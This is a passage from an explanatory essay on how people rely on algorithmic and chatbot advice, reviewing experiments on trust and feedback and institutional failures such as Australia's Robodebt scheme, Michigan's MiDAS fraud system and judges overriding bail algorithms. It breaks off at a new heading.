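In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) gave people a chatbot adviser whose record ranged from perfect to very poor. In the first of four experiments, 123 American psychology students answered 30 questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, each with two possible answers. One question was whether a billiard ball or the Earth, shrunk to the same size, would be smoother. The students got 49 per cent right, about the same as guessing.

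Each student then discussed five of the questions with the adviser, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, for up to five minutes each. The researchers told the adviser which answer to argue for. On the first four questions, it argued for the right answer every time in one group, twice in another, and for the wrong answer every time in a third. After each conversation, the student gave a final answer and then saw the correct one.

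On the fifth question, which the student had felt unsure about, the adviser always disagreed with her first answer. Students switched to the adviser's answer 95 per cent of the time if it had been right on all four earlier questions, 80 per cent if it had been right on two and 61 per cent if it had been wrong on all four. Its record clearly affected their choices, but 61 per cent is still well above the roughly 40 per cent that the researchers would expect by chance from students with so little confidence in their first answer. Switching wasn't necessarily a mistake, because the adviser was right on this question for about half of the students.

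The second experiment, with 128 students, was the same except that nobody saw the correct answers. The three groups now switched 90, 88 and 89 per cent of the time, so the adviser's record made no difference.

For the third experiment, Jones and colleagues randomly assigned 420 students to get feedback or not. To make the students harder to persuade, the last question this time was one they had already answered correctly and with great confidence (95 per cent on average). The adviser always recommended the wrong answer. Half of the students had no conversation with the adviser and saw only a one-line hint naming that answer. The table shows the share of students who gave up their correct answer.

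| | Adviser right four times before | Adviser wrong four times before |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, no feedback | 38% | 48% |
| One-line hint, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| One-line hint, no feedback | 19% | 16% |

With feedback, students relied far more on the adviser that had been right. Without it, they followed the bad adviser slightly more often than the good one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

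The 67 per cent also shows a limit of feedback. These students had the right answer, but two-thirds of them gave it up when an adviser with a perfect record disagreed. Among students who had the same good adviser but no feedback, only 38 per cent did so. It is reasonable to follow an adviser that has been right four times out of four, but doing so leads to a mistake when the fifth case is the exception. The students had learned from the four earlier outcomes how much to rely on the adviser, but could not have learned from them how to recognise an exception.

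Students without feedback did notice some of the bad arguments. When the adviser disagreed with them on the first four questions, they switched answers 81 per cent of the time if it was arguing for the correct answer and 48 per cent if it was not. But this didn't make them more suspicious of the adviser later. Jones and colleagues suggest that the students were confident enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable. If so, a user can catch an error without learning to doubt the adviser's later advice.

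Even with feedback, students could not tell why the adviser was wrong. In the first experiment, those with the always-wrong adviser thought errors (average rating 5.7 out of 7) and instructions to mislead them (5.9) were about equally likely explanations. The reason affects whether to trust the adviser on other subjects, because one that makes mistakes about physics may still be reliable elsewhere, while one instructed to mislead probably isn't.

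In the fourth experiment, 263 American adults recruited online got advice from either GPT-5 or another participant, and everyone got feedback. When the adviser disagreed with them on the first question, people switched to GPT-5's answer 83 per cent of the time and to the human's 50 per cent of the time. By the last question, they followed GPT-5 90 per cent of the time if it had always been right and 55 per cent if it had been right only half the time. People therefore trusted the chatbot before they had any evidence about it, and feedback mostly reduced that trust.

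In some ways, these experiments make learning unusually easy, because outside a laboratory hardly any adviser is wrong every time and people rarely get indisputable feedback within seconds. In other ways they make it hard, because participants had only five short conversations in one sitting and nobody paid them for correct answers. The first three experiments used students at a single university and a model that OpenAI has since withdrawn, and the fourth had no comparison group without feedback. People might learn more over months of use, but only if they find out when the advice was wrong.

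### Following more, or following better?

Feedback could improve decisions by teaching people to follow a good algorithm more often or to recognize when it is wrong. *Will We Trust What We Don't Understand?* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2021) reports two online experiments, with 800 and 711 participants, that help distinguish these effects. Participants read about couples who had met at a speed-dating event and estimated the chance that each couple would want a second date. They then saw an AI's estimate and could revise their own. Some learned the actual outcome after each couple, and some saw a chart of the factors that had influenced the AI's estimate.

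The researchers measured reliance by the weight of advice, which is how far someone moves towards the advice as a share of the distance she could have moved:

weight of advice = (initial estimate − final estimate) / (initial estimate − AI's estimate).

If a participant first says 30 per cent, the AI says 70 and she settles on 50, the weight she gives the advice is (30 − 50) / (30 − 70) = 0.5. It is 0 if she ignores the advice and 1 if she adopts it completely. Ahn and colleagues left out cases in which the participant's first estimate and the AI's were less than 15 points apart, because participants could only answer in steps of 5 points. The weight measures how much the advice influenced her, regardless of whether the advice was accurate.

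Outcome feedback raised the weight of advice by about 0.3 standard deviations in both experiments (95 per cent confidence intervals 0.16 to 0.44 and 0.10 to 0.44). The charts raised it by 0.09 to 0.15 standard deviations, and in three of the four comparisons the confidence interval included zero. Feedback also made the final estimates more accurate in the first experiment and in the two combined, but the gain was small and not significant in the second alone.

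The figures for participants who saw no charts suggest where this gain came from.

| | No feedback | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates that improved after the advice | 57% | 57% |
| Average fall in error for those estimates | 30.7% | 43.3% |
| Estimates that got worse after the advice | 21% | 23% |
| Average rise in error for those estimates | 62.3% | 71.7% |
| Overall fall in error | 14.6% | 18.5% |

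Feedback hardly changed the share of people's estimates that got worse, which should have fallen if they had learned to recognise the AI's mistakes. They moved further towards the AI's estimates both when this helped and when it hurt. Because the AI was more accurate than the participants on average, following it more closely reduced their error overall, as it did for the car buyers who saw richer displays. Ten couples may also be too few for people to learn where such an AI goes wrong. Ahn and colleagues conclude that trust rose more than performance.

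### Judging an adviser by whether it agrees

People who never see outcomes can still see whether an algorithm agrees with them. *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited* (Lu and Yin, 2021) tested whether people use this agreement to decide how much to rely on the algorithm. Its 301 participants predicted whether people at speed-dating events would want to see their dates again. For each of the first 20 cases, most people in a pilot study had given the same answer and felt sure of it. One group's model gave this popular answer in all 20 cases, another's in 14, and a third's in 8. All three models were right in 14 of the 20 cases.

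In the next ten cases, which people found difficult, every participant saw the same predictions. Those whose model had matched their own judgments most followed it more often than those whose model had matched them least, both when it was right and when it was wrong. They also thought it was more accurate, more competent and easier to understand, although it had performed no better.

How good a guide agreement is depends on how often people are right when they feel sure. Suppose a person is right in a share *h* of such cases, a program is right in a share *q*, and their errors are independent. On a question with two answers, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens in

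*h* × *q* + (1 − *h*) × (1 − *q*)

of cases. If she is right 90 per cent of the time, she will agree with an 80 per cent accurate program in 74 per cent of cases and with a 60 per cent accurate one in 58 per cent. The gap of 16 points is large enough to notice eventually. But in the experiments by Jones and colleagues, whose questions were deliberately difficult, 45 per cent of the answers that people gave with at least 90 per cent confidence were wrong. With *h* at 0.55, the two agreement rates are 53 and 51 per cent, and nobody could tell the programs apart this way.

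Agreement is misleading when a person and an algorithm tend to make the same mistakes. A recruiter who overrates applicants from her own university will often agree with a program trained on her past decisions, and may take this as a sign that the program is good. She will also tend to distrust a program without that bias, because its ratings will often differ from hers on candidates she feels sure about. Lu and Yin warn that people who judge by agreement may rely too much on models that share their biases and too little on models that would compensate for them.

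In a second experiment, with 466 participants, Lu and Yin showed everyone the model's accuracy on the first 20 cases, either 50 or 80 per cent, before the last ten began. Participants' reliance on the model now depended on this figure, and the level of agreement no longer had a significant effect. People seem to judge a model by agreement when they have nothing better to go on, and to stop doing so when someone tells them how often it is right.

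### Explanations with and without feedback

Most research on people who decide with AI has not given them this information. In a 2024 meta-analysis of 74 studies, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone compared people working with an AI to the better of the two working alone. On average, the combination did worse. It tended to do better when people alone outperformed the AI, and worse when the AI alone outperformed people. The hypothetical loan officer in the first section would also fall short by this standard, because the bank would have done better by following the score every time.

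In *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human—AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the same 74 studies to see whether participants had a chance to learn. The typical study had one session, no practice, 30 trials and no outcome feedback. Only 10 studies included a condition with feedback, and only three of those reported how people's use of the AI changed over time.

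The researchers then compared results with and without feedback using Hedges' *g*, which expresses a difference in standard deviations. If test scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a *g* of 0.30 means the human and algorithm together scored 3 points higher than the better of the two alone. The brackets contain 95 per cent credible intervals, the ranges that have a 95 per cent probability of containing the true value according to the statistical model.

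| | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All studies | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) |
| Studies in which the AI gave explanations | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) |

In the studies where the AI gave explanations, feedback made an estimated difference of 0.60, with an interval from 0 to 0.94. Where the AI gave no explanations, feedback did not seem to matter. In the table, only the loss when people got explanations without feedback is clearly different from zero. Both estimates with feedback are compatible with no gain, and the more favourable one is based on only 24 results.

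Berger and colleagues think explanations become useful once people can learn how to interpret them. A viewer who sees that a program labeled an image "cat" mostly because of the grass, as in the earlier example, may not know what to make of this. After learning that several such labels were wrong, she can treat the grass as a warning sign. This differs from using an explanation to check a single answer on the spot, and it could work even where such a check is impossible.

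None of the 74 studies randomly assigned which participants got feedback. Researchers who provide feedback may also choose tasks that people can learn, or recruit more motivated participants, and either could produce the same pattern. Berger and colleagues repeated the analysis with each of the other study characteristics that Vaccaro and colleagues had recorded, and the direction of the results stayed the same. With ten studies, this can rule out only a few alternative explanations.

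Ahn and colleagues randomised both feedback and explanations, and found no sign that the two worked better together, for either reliance or accuracy. This is evidence against the idea that feedback generally makes explanations useful, but it is not decisive, because participants had only ten couples to learn from and the charts showed influential factors but not when the AI tended to fail. A fairer test would give people a few hundred cases and an AI with a recognisable weakness.

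### Dropping a better algorithm after it errs

Accurate feedback can also lead people to worse decisions. In 2015, Dietvorst and colleagues published experiments on algorithm aversion, the tendency to abandon an algorithm after seeing it err, even when it errs less than the alternative. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju summarise the finding in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) as a greater loss of trust after a few visible errors than those errors justify.

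An invented example shows how much one error should count. A shop manager correctly predicts whether a product will sell out 65 per cent of the time. She gets a forecasting program and thinks it is equally likely to be an 80 per cent accurate program or a 60 per cent accurate one. She therefore expects it to be right 70 per cent of the time and should follow it. Its first forecast is wrong. A 60 per cent program makes mistakes twice as often as an 80 per cent one, so the chance that she has the better program falls from a half to a third. She should now expect it to be right about 67 per cent of the time, which is still better than her own 65 per cent.

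If she gives up on the program at this point and it was the better one, she will make 15 more mistakes in every hundred forecasts. Many users would be tempted to do the same, since even a program that is right 80 per cent of the time has a 67 per cent chance of making at least one mistake in its first five forecasts.

She could also stop following the program because of bad luck rather than poor reasoning. If its first two forecasts are both wrong, her estimate of its accuracy should fall to 64 per cent, just below her own accuracy, and she would be right to stop following it on the evidence she has. The program may still do better than she does, but she will only find out if she keeps comparing its forecasts with her sales. A manager who relies on a bad program, by contrast, keeps seeing its mistakes. Feedback is therefore better at correcting too much reliance than too little, much as a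 bank learns whether the loans it grants are repaid but not whether the ones it refuses would have been.

The evidence that people behave this way is mixed. Ahn and colleagues found something like aversion in an exploratory analysis. When participants had moved towards the AI's estimate and feedback showed that their own original estimate had been better, they gave the AI less weight when judging the next couple, and their next estimate was less accurate. But feedback raised reliance overall, so these drops were temporary. People may hold an error against an algorithm mainly when they would have got that case right themselves.

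In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, many people kept following an adviser that had been wrong every time, which is the opposite of aversion. They note that earlier researchers also reported "algorithm appreciation", in which people trust an algorithm too much. One possible reason these results differ from findings of aversion is that a chatbot gives people a new reason to believe it each time, while a sales forecast offers only a number and its past record. Students who had seen four errors gave in 21 per cent of the time after a conversation with the chatbot, but 6 per cent of the time when they saw only a hint.

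### Too few cases to tell

Even someone who reacts to every outcome exactly as she should needs many outcomes to judge how accurate a program is. Establishing that a program is right 80 per cent of the time rather than 70 takes about 119 cases, by the sample-size formula given earlier for detecting drift and with the same tolerance for error. The studies that Berger and colleagues examined had a median of 30 trials. If two people each tried a different program for 30 cases, one 80 per cent accurate and the other 70, the worse program would come out ahead about 15 per cent of the time and tie about 8 per cent of the time.

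The students with the always-right or always-wrong adviser had a much easier task, since four outcomes were enough to tell those two apart. More realistic advisers are harder to tell apart. One that is right 70 per cent of the time has a 24 per cent chance of getting its first four answers right, and one that is right 80 per cent of the time has a 41 per cent chance, so four correct answers are only weak evidence for the better adviser.

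Learning when to overrule an algorithm takes longer than learning how good it is in general. The loan officer disagrees with the score on 50 applications a month. Suppose 5 of these come from self-employed people, and she suspects the score misjudges them. She should overrule it for this group only if it is wrong in most of those disagreements. She needs about 38 such cases to distinguish a score that is right 40 per cent of the time from one that is right 60 per cent of the time. Collecting them takes nearly eight months, even if she learns every outcome immediately.

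If the bank pooled the records of fifty officers with the same suspicion, it would have those 38 cases in less than a week. It could then give all of them a figure for how the score performs on self-employed applicants, so that no officer would have to learn this from experience. Judging by Lu and Yin's second experiment, many of them would use the figure.

### When the advice gets worse

A user who has learned how far to rely on an algorithm may have to relearn this if the algorithm changes. In *Interacting with fallible AI*, Peters and Scharlau (2025) lowered the quality of advice partway through an experiment. Their 131 participants sorted images into two categories, such as real photographs and AI-generated ones, first alone and then with advice that supposedly came from an AI. In the advised session, the advice was right about 90 per cent of the time for the first 72 images, fell in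 steps to 75, 60 and 45 per cent over the next 72, and returned to 90 per cent for the last 72.

The researchers measured performance by *d*′, a statistic that is zero for someone who cannot tell the categories apart and rises as they get better at it. It averaged about 2.0 at first, fell to between 1.3 and 1.4 while the advice was bad, and returned to about 2.0 afterwards. Following the bad advice therefore hurt participants' performance considerably. Over the whole session, they accepted 45 per cent of the wrong recommendations and 86 per cent of the right ones.

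Peters and Scharlau expected that a period of bad advice would teach people to reject errors, so that they would do better afterwards than before. People did no better, but this was not necessarily a failure to learn. The advice had become good again by then, so people who relied on it as they had at the start were doing the right thing, whether or not they had noticed the change.

The participants' own reports do little to settle this. According to the paper's results and conclusion, trust in the advice fell after the worst stretch and did not recover when the quality of the advice did. According to its abstract, trust rose. If trust did fall, people kept benefiting from advice they said they trusted less, which would be another case where reliance did not match trust.

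Before the advised session, the researchers also warned half of the participants that the AI could make mistakes, that these might be obvious to a human, and that they should stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on it. The warning did not clearly reduce the harm from wrong advice, and those who got it benefited slightly less from right advice. A general warning gives people no information about which recommendations to doubt. Many chatbots display a similar notice. Peters and Scharlau think their result casts doubt on how much such notices help, although they mention another experiment in which a notice that stayed on screen throughout reduced over-reliance.

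### One assistant, several tasks

Learning when to rely on a general-purpose assistant is harder because its accuracy can differ greatly between tasks. Biswas and colleagues had 240 American adults use the same simulated assistant for three tasks in random order, with ten rounds of each. The researchers scripted it to be right 30 per cent of the time when checking grammar, 60 per cent when planning a day trip and 90 per cent when answering questions about photographs. In each round, participants either accepted the assistant's answer or worked out their own. They then saw the correct answer and estimated the chance the assistant would be right next time.

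Their estimates moved in the right direction, but only about half as far as they should have. One way to calculate how far an estimate should move is to treat the starting belief as an imagined record. If someone expects 60 per cent accuracy about as firmly as if she had seen ten cases, her imagined record is 6 right answers and 4 wrong ones. When she sees another wrong answer, the record becomes 6 right out of 11, so her estimate should fall to about 55 per cent. If she moved only half as far, it would fall to about 57.

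Slow updating can coexist with algorithm aversion, in which people overreact to a few errors, because a small change in belief can reverse a decision to accept or reject an answer. If the manager thinks that the program is right 67 per cent of the time and that she is right 65 per cent of the time, a drop of 3 points in her opinion of the program would make her stop following it altogether. An observer who saw only her decisions would think that she had lost all faith in it. Biswas and colleagues found that people's beliefs about the assistant's accuracy were the main influence on whether they accepted its answers.

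Participants also carried their beliefs from one task to the next. Those who expected accuracy to be 10 points higher at the end of one task expected it to be 3 to 4 points higher at the start of the next. For example, if one person finished the grammar task expecting 40 per cent accuracy and another finished it expecting 80, the first would start the trip-planning task with an expectation 12 to 16 points lower.

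Biswas and colleagues treat this carry-over as a departure from rationality, because the assistant's accuracy in one task was unrelated to its accuracy in another. But participants had no way of knowing that, and with a real assistant, good answers about photographs may well be some evidence of good answers about grammar, so a modest carry-over is not obviously a mistake. It does harm when performance is as uneven as it was here, because a person who has just seen ten rounds of mostly correct answers about photographs starts out expecting too much of an assistant that gets seven in ten grammar questions wrong. In the experiment, she could see the correct answer after every sentence and lower her expectations. A student who uses a chatbot to correct an essay usually can't check its corrections this way, and may keep the confidence she gained on questions where it did well.

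## Does feedback lead to a correction?

The harm from a fault depends on how long an institution takes to correct it as well as to detect it. If detection takes *T* weeks and correction another *R*, the institution makes

*v* × (*T* + *R*) × (*p*₁ − *p*₀)

extra mistakes. The office in the earlier example, with 50 cases a week, made 8 extra mistakes in the 8 weeks it needed to detect a doubled error rate. If its managers then took three years to act, it would make 164.

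An error leads to a change in the rule only if someone notices it, reports it and is believed, and the report reaches a person with authority who corrects the case and then changes the rule. Suppose each of these six steps succeeds 80 per cent of the time. One person who encounters the error then has a 26 per cent chance of getting the rule changed. If ten people encounter it, and their chances are independent, there is a 95 per cent chance that at least one of them will get it changed.

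Thousands of reports may do no more than a single report to get an institution to correct a fault. They may all go to the same few officials, and an official who dismisses one report is likely to dismiss the next for the same reason.

### How Robodebt calculated debts

In Australia's Robodebt scheme, error reports failed at nearly every step. From 2015 to 2019, the Department of Human Services, which paid benefits through its agency Centrelink, ran this increasingly automated scheme to recover money from people it suspected of under-reporting their wages. A separate Department of Social Services was responsible for benefit law and policy. The government later appointed a public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), which made 57 recommendations. *Report* (2023), in the Tasmanian Times, reprints the Commission's overview, which explains how the scheme calculated debts.

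A person's benefit depended on what she earned each fortnight, but the tax office gave Human Services only the total an employer had reported, often for a whole year. If this total didn't match what the person had declared, the department asked her to explain the difference online. If she didn't reply, or confirmed the total, the software divided it evenly across the fortnights it covered. If this average was too high for the benefit she had received in a fortnight, the department treated the excess benefit as a debt.

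Suppose a student claims a benefit for the first 13 fortnights of the tax year, when she has no wages. She then stops claiming and earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the other 13. She declares everything correctly. Her employer reports A$26,000 for the year, which averages A$1,000 over 26 fortnights, so she seems to have hidden A$1,000 of income in every fortnight on benefit. Under a simplified rule that cuts the benefit by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight, she appears to owe A$450 for each of those 13 fortnights. That is A$5,850, or A$6,435 with the scheme's 10 per cent penalty.

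Human Services had compared its records with the tax office's for years before Robodebt. Compliance officers picked out about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year, contacted the recipients and, if necessary, asked employers for details. Under Robodebt, recipients had to disprove the debt themselves, sometimes with payslips from five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. Staff left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters to make people respond online.

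### Who objected

The first objections came in late 2014, before the scheme began, when lawyers at Social Services advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. Human Services also had evidence that the calculation was inaccurate. According to the Attorney-General's Department, in *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023), an internal analysis in 2014 found that just over 95 per cent of debts calculated by averaging differed from the amount that staff calculated by hand. Human Services therefore knew that its method was unreliable before it charged anyone, although some of the differences may have been small and the figure does not mean that 95 per cent of people owed nothing.

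In February 2015 officials told two ministers that the law would have to change. A month later, the proposal that went to a Cabinet committee did not mention averaging and described legislation as unnecessary. The committee approved the proposal. The government expected the wider package of measures to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through this scheme.

Human Services then tried the process on 2,600 people, about 60 per cent of whom did not respond. The department could have inferred that most debts would be based on averages, because the process used averaging when people didn't reply. Staff drafted a briefing on the results for the department's secretary, its most senior official, but a manager stopped it. By late January 2017 the online system had used averaging to charge 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those who had gone through it.

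Compliance officers saw the problem in individual files. One of them, Colleen Taylor, took her concerns to her supervisor, a help desk and her directors in 2016. In January 2017 the secretary assured staff that the department had not changed how it assessed income. Taylor wrote back that the secretary was being misled, according to The Canberra Times. The Commission found that the secretary failed to engage with her concerns.

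By then the scheme had expanded: in September 2016 it went from a trial with about 1,000 people to 20,000 letters a week. Many recipients could see the error at once, since they knew which months they had worked. By December newspapers were reporting many of their stories, and the Australian Council of Social Service, which represents welfare organisations, had written to the minister to explain what was wrong with averaging. Peter Whiteford, a professor who warned about averaging in 2017, told ANU Reporter, in *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts*, that he had thought "they can't possibly have done that".

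Human Services measured its success by the share of its letters that led to a debt, which it announced was about 80 per cent in the second half of 2016. Critics called the remaining 20 per cent the error rate. Under both measures, every debt counted as correct. But the department created a debt when it averaged the income of someone who had not replied, so a high share of debts was not evidence that people owed the money.

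### Why the objections did not stop it

From 2017 the objections came from people with more authority, and officials found ways to contain each one.

| Year | Source of the objection | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government | Social Services misled him about its legal advice, and he reported that the debts were accurate |
| 2017 | Administrative Appeals Tribunal | Human Services corrected the debts in question and continued averaging |
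| 2017 | PricewaterhouseCoopers, hired to improve the scheme | Human Services never took delivery of its critical report |
| 2018 | Clayton Utz, a law firm | Its draft advice that averaging was unlawful went no further within Social Services |
| 2019 | Federal Court cases | Human Services recalculated one woman's debt, then conceded the next case |

The Ombudsman's investigation did more harm than no investigation would have done. Social Services first withheld its lawyers' 2014 advice from him, then supplied it with the false explanation that Human Services had since changed the scheme. His April 2017 report left out the question of legality and said that the system raised accurate debts from the available information. For the next two years, ministers and officials cited the report as proof that the scheme was lawful. An overseer who depends on the operator for evidence can give a faulty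 system credibility it would not otherwise have had.

The tribunal was independent and could cancel debts. In March 2017 one of its members ruled that an average was not enough evidence of a debt. That reasoning applied to every debt based on an average, but Human Services treated the ruling as a correction to one person's file. It neither appealed nor changed the calculation. The tribunal did not publish decisions at this level, so other people with the same kind of debt could not easily learn of them.

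The department tried the same approach in court. It recalculated Madeleine Masterton's debt within a week of her application in February 2019, and later reduced it to nil in the hope of ending the case. This corrected her debt but avoided a ruling that would have helped everyone else. The case still led the government's lawyers to consult the Solicitor-General, who advised on 24 September that an average alone could not establish a debt. The minister learned of this advice five weeks later. On 19 November, nearly three years after the public outcry began, he announced that the department would stop raising debts this way.

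In 2020 the government agreed to refund A$746 million to about 381,000 people and to write off A$1.751 billion in debts. *Accountability and justice* had earlier estimated that about 433,000 people had received such debts. The government had budgeted for the scheme to save A$4.772 billion. It saved about A$406 million and spent A$971 million, a net cost of A$565 million. These figures exclude the harm to recipients. The Commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after the department pursued them for debts, and was confident there had been other such deaths.

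The Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which investigated a narrower set of events. *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One official had misled Social Services staff while they prepared the 2015 proposal, and the other had misled the Ombudsman. The report cleared the other four people, including the secretary who received Taylor's email. Dishonesty therefore explains part of the failure, but the scheme also survived because many people left the decision to someone else. For example, the official who commissioned the Clayton Utz advice left the department without having it finalised.

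### Michigan's fraud system

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used software called MiDAS to identify fraud and set penalties. A federal appeals court summarised the claimants' allegations in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019). The claimants said MiDAS sent questionnaires about discrepancies to online accounts that many people no longer checked, and counted a failure to reply as fraud. They also alleged that it spread a quarter's wages evenly over the weeks, much as Robodebt spread a year's wages over fortnights.

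The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency stopped automatic fraud decisions in August 2015. In February 2017 it settled a federal lawsuit by formally committing to the reforms it had made since then, as it announced in *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017). It was also reviewing about 28,000 fraud decisions from 2013 to 2015. *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports that the agency had reversed 47.5 per cent of those it reviewed that year. The rate for all 28,000 may have been different, but the agency had clearly accused thousands of people wrongly.

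A claimant who had never intended to deceive anyone knew the accusation was wrong as soon as she read it, but she may have waited two to four years for the agency to reexamine her case. Compensation took longer. Grant Bauserman sued the agency in September 2015, and six years later the Michigan Supreme Court was still hearing arguments in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* about whether he could seek damages. In 2022 the court decided that he could.

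While the lawsuits were under way, Gongwer, a news service that covers state politics, noted that Michigan had never explained whether the software had malfunctioned or people had given it the wrong rules. An agency that stops using a faulty system without finding the cause can protect future claimants, but it may build the same fault into the replacement.

### The person who is supposed to override

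Institutions often respond to such failures by having a person approve each decision. Whether this helps depends on how good that person's overrides are. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied judges in an American city who received an algorithm's recommendation about whether to release each defendant before trial. The court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so the researchers could compare misconduct among the defendants each judge released with estimated misconduct if the algorithm had chosen the same number to release.

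Angelova and colleagues found that 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most judges' overrides were no better than random. The remaining 10 per cent outperformed the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness. A court that banned overrides would avoid many mistakes but lose these judges' better decisions.

Identifying them would be better, but it takes time. By the sample-size formula used earlier, a court needs about 150 overrides with known outcomes to distinguish a judge who is right in 60 per cent of them from one who is right in half. A judge who makes 50 overrides a year would take three years, and longer if she mostly overrides to detain people.

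Considerations other than accuracy also affect judges' decisions. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright compared bail cases with and without a recommendation. A lenient recommendation raised the number of lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in borderline cases. Albright suggests that a recommendation changes the consequences of a decision for the judge. For example, if a defendant she released commits a crime, a judge may face less criticism if she can point to the algorithm's advice.

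Public scrutiny did not make judges better at using the advice either. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges seeking re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal shortly afterwards, and misconduct by defendants hardly changed. Since voters see only the mistaken releases, their scrutiny pushes judges towards detention whether or not the algorithm is right.

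In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the law professors Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price argue that adding a person is not enough to fix an automated system, because the combination has its own faults and may have the weaknesses of both person and machine. They criticise lawmakers for requiring a human without specifying the person's role. The person may be there to correct errors, give reasons, treat people with dignity or take the blame, and these roles require different skills and powers. Someone who is good at explaining a refusal to an upset applicant may lack the time and information to check whether the refusal was right.

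In 2017, the minister required a manual step before the Robodebt system calculated a debt by averaging. The staff who carried out this step were there to complete the process and had no authority to reject averaging itself. In the three financial years from mid-2017, the department still used averaging for 52 to 66 per cent of debts. To correct the error, staff would have needed evidence of each person's fortnightly earnings, and permission to close the file when they had no such evidence.

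A good overseer may also lose the skill to correct an algorithm. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied this at four Polish centres that introduced AI to help doctors find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. After the centres introduced the AI, the date of the examination determined whether a doctor used it. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

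Before they started using the AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 per cent). Afterwards, when they worked without it, they did so in 145 of 648 (22.4 per cent). The difference was 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) and remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age, sex and other factors. The researchers suggest that doctors who get used to the AI's prompts may become less attentive without them.

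But this was a before-and-after comparison, so other changes may explain the fall. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, pointed out that the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, and tired doctors may find fewer adenomas. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built up over thousands of examinations. In the later period, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, a smaller share than they had found without it in the earlier period. Loss of skill is unlikely to explain that unless the AI was of little help, so the workload or the patients had probably changed too.

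The study is therefore an early warning, not proof, that doctors lose their skill. A hospital could learn more by having doctors work without AI on one day in five, chosen at random, for several years. This would help doctors keep up their skills and show how well they work without AI, but if the AI does find more adenomas, patients examined on those days would miss the benefit.

### What to settle before launch

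Once a system is in use, the people who would have to stop it often have budgets or reputations that depend on it. An institution should therefore decide before launch how it will respond to evidence of problems. At minimum, it should name one person who has the authority to suspend the system and access to complaints, audits and legal advice. Two departments shared responsibility for Robodebt, and each could blame the other. The named person should also have a deputy who can make the decision if she goes on leave or changes jobs.

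She then needs a threshold for suspension. For example, Human Services could have recalculated 100 randomly chosen debts by hand each week and suspended the scheme if more than 10 were wrong by over A$50. Human Services itself found that 95 per cent of averaged debts differed from the manual calculation, so the scheme would probably have failed this test in its first week. The rule should make suspension the default, so that anyone who wants to continue has to give written reasons. The Commission recommended a similar rule for legal advice, under which a department would have to finalise a draft within three months of receiving it or record why it had decided not to.

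Some systemic faults can be identified from one case. A wrong diagnosis may be an isolated error, but a tribunal's finding that a calculation is unlawful applies to every case in which the institution uses it. A single authoritative ruling should therefore trigger a review of the whole system. If Human Services had suspended averaging after the tribunal's decision in March 2017, the practice would have ended 32 months earlier than it did.

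The threshold also depends on what the institution will do while the system is off. Suppose an algorithm's error rate doubles from 2 to 4 per cent, while staff working by hand make mistakes in 6 per cent of cases. Unless the new errors are more serious, switching the algorithm off would make matters worse, and the owner should keep using it while someone repairs it. For Human Services, the alternative was to go back to checking about 20,000 files a year by hand. Robodebt sent out that many letters in a week, but the Commission thought those files had probably contained most of the money worth recovering.

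People need a way to appeal a decision without having to understand the algorithm. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended a clear path to review, and no recovery of a debt while the person disputes it unless the law expressly allows recovery. It also recommended that Services Australia, the successor to Human Services, identify tribunal cases that raise wider legal questions and bring them to senior officials' attention. Otherwise, an appeals system can correct individual cases for years without leading anyone to change the rule.

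Most people do not appeal. If a faulty rule produces 1,000 wrong debts and 50 people appeal successfully, the other 950 people still have a wrong debt. The institution therefore has to search for past cases with the same fault and correct them without waiting for complaints. This requires records of the data and the version of the algorithm behind each decision, which are easy to keep from the start but may be impossible to reconstruct later.

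None of these arrangements would stop officials determined to hide a fault. Holmes, who led the Commission, doubted that any reform could prevent another Robodebt if the government of the day lacked the will. Outsiders therefore need enough information to act when the owner doesn't. The Commission recommended that the tribunal's successor publish significant decisions, that agencies open their algorithms to independent experts, and that the government consider creating a body to audit automated decisions. According to Services Australia, the government accepted all the recommendations, at least in principle, in November 2023.

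### What the law requires

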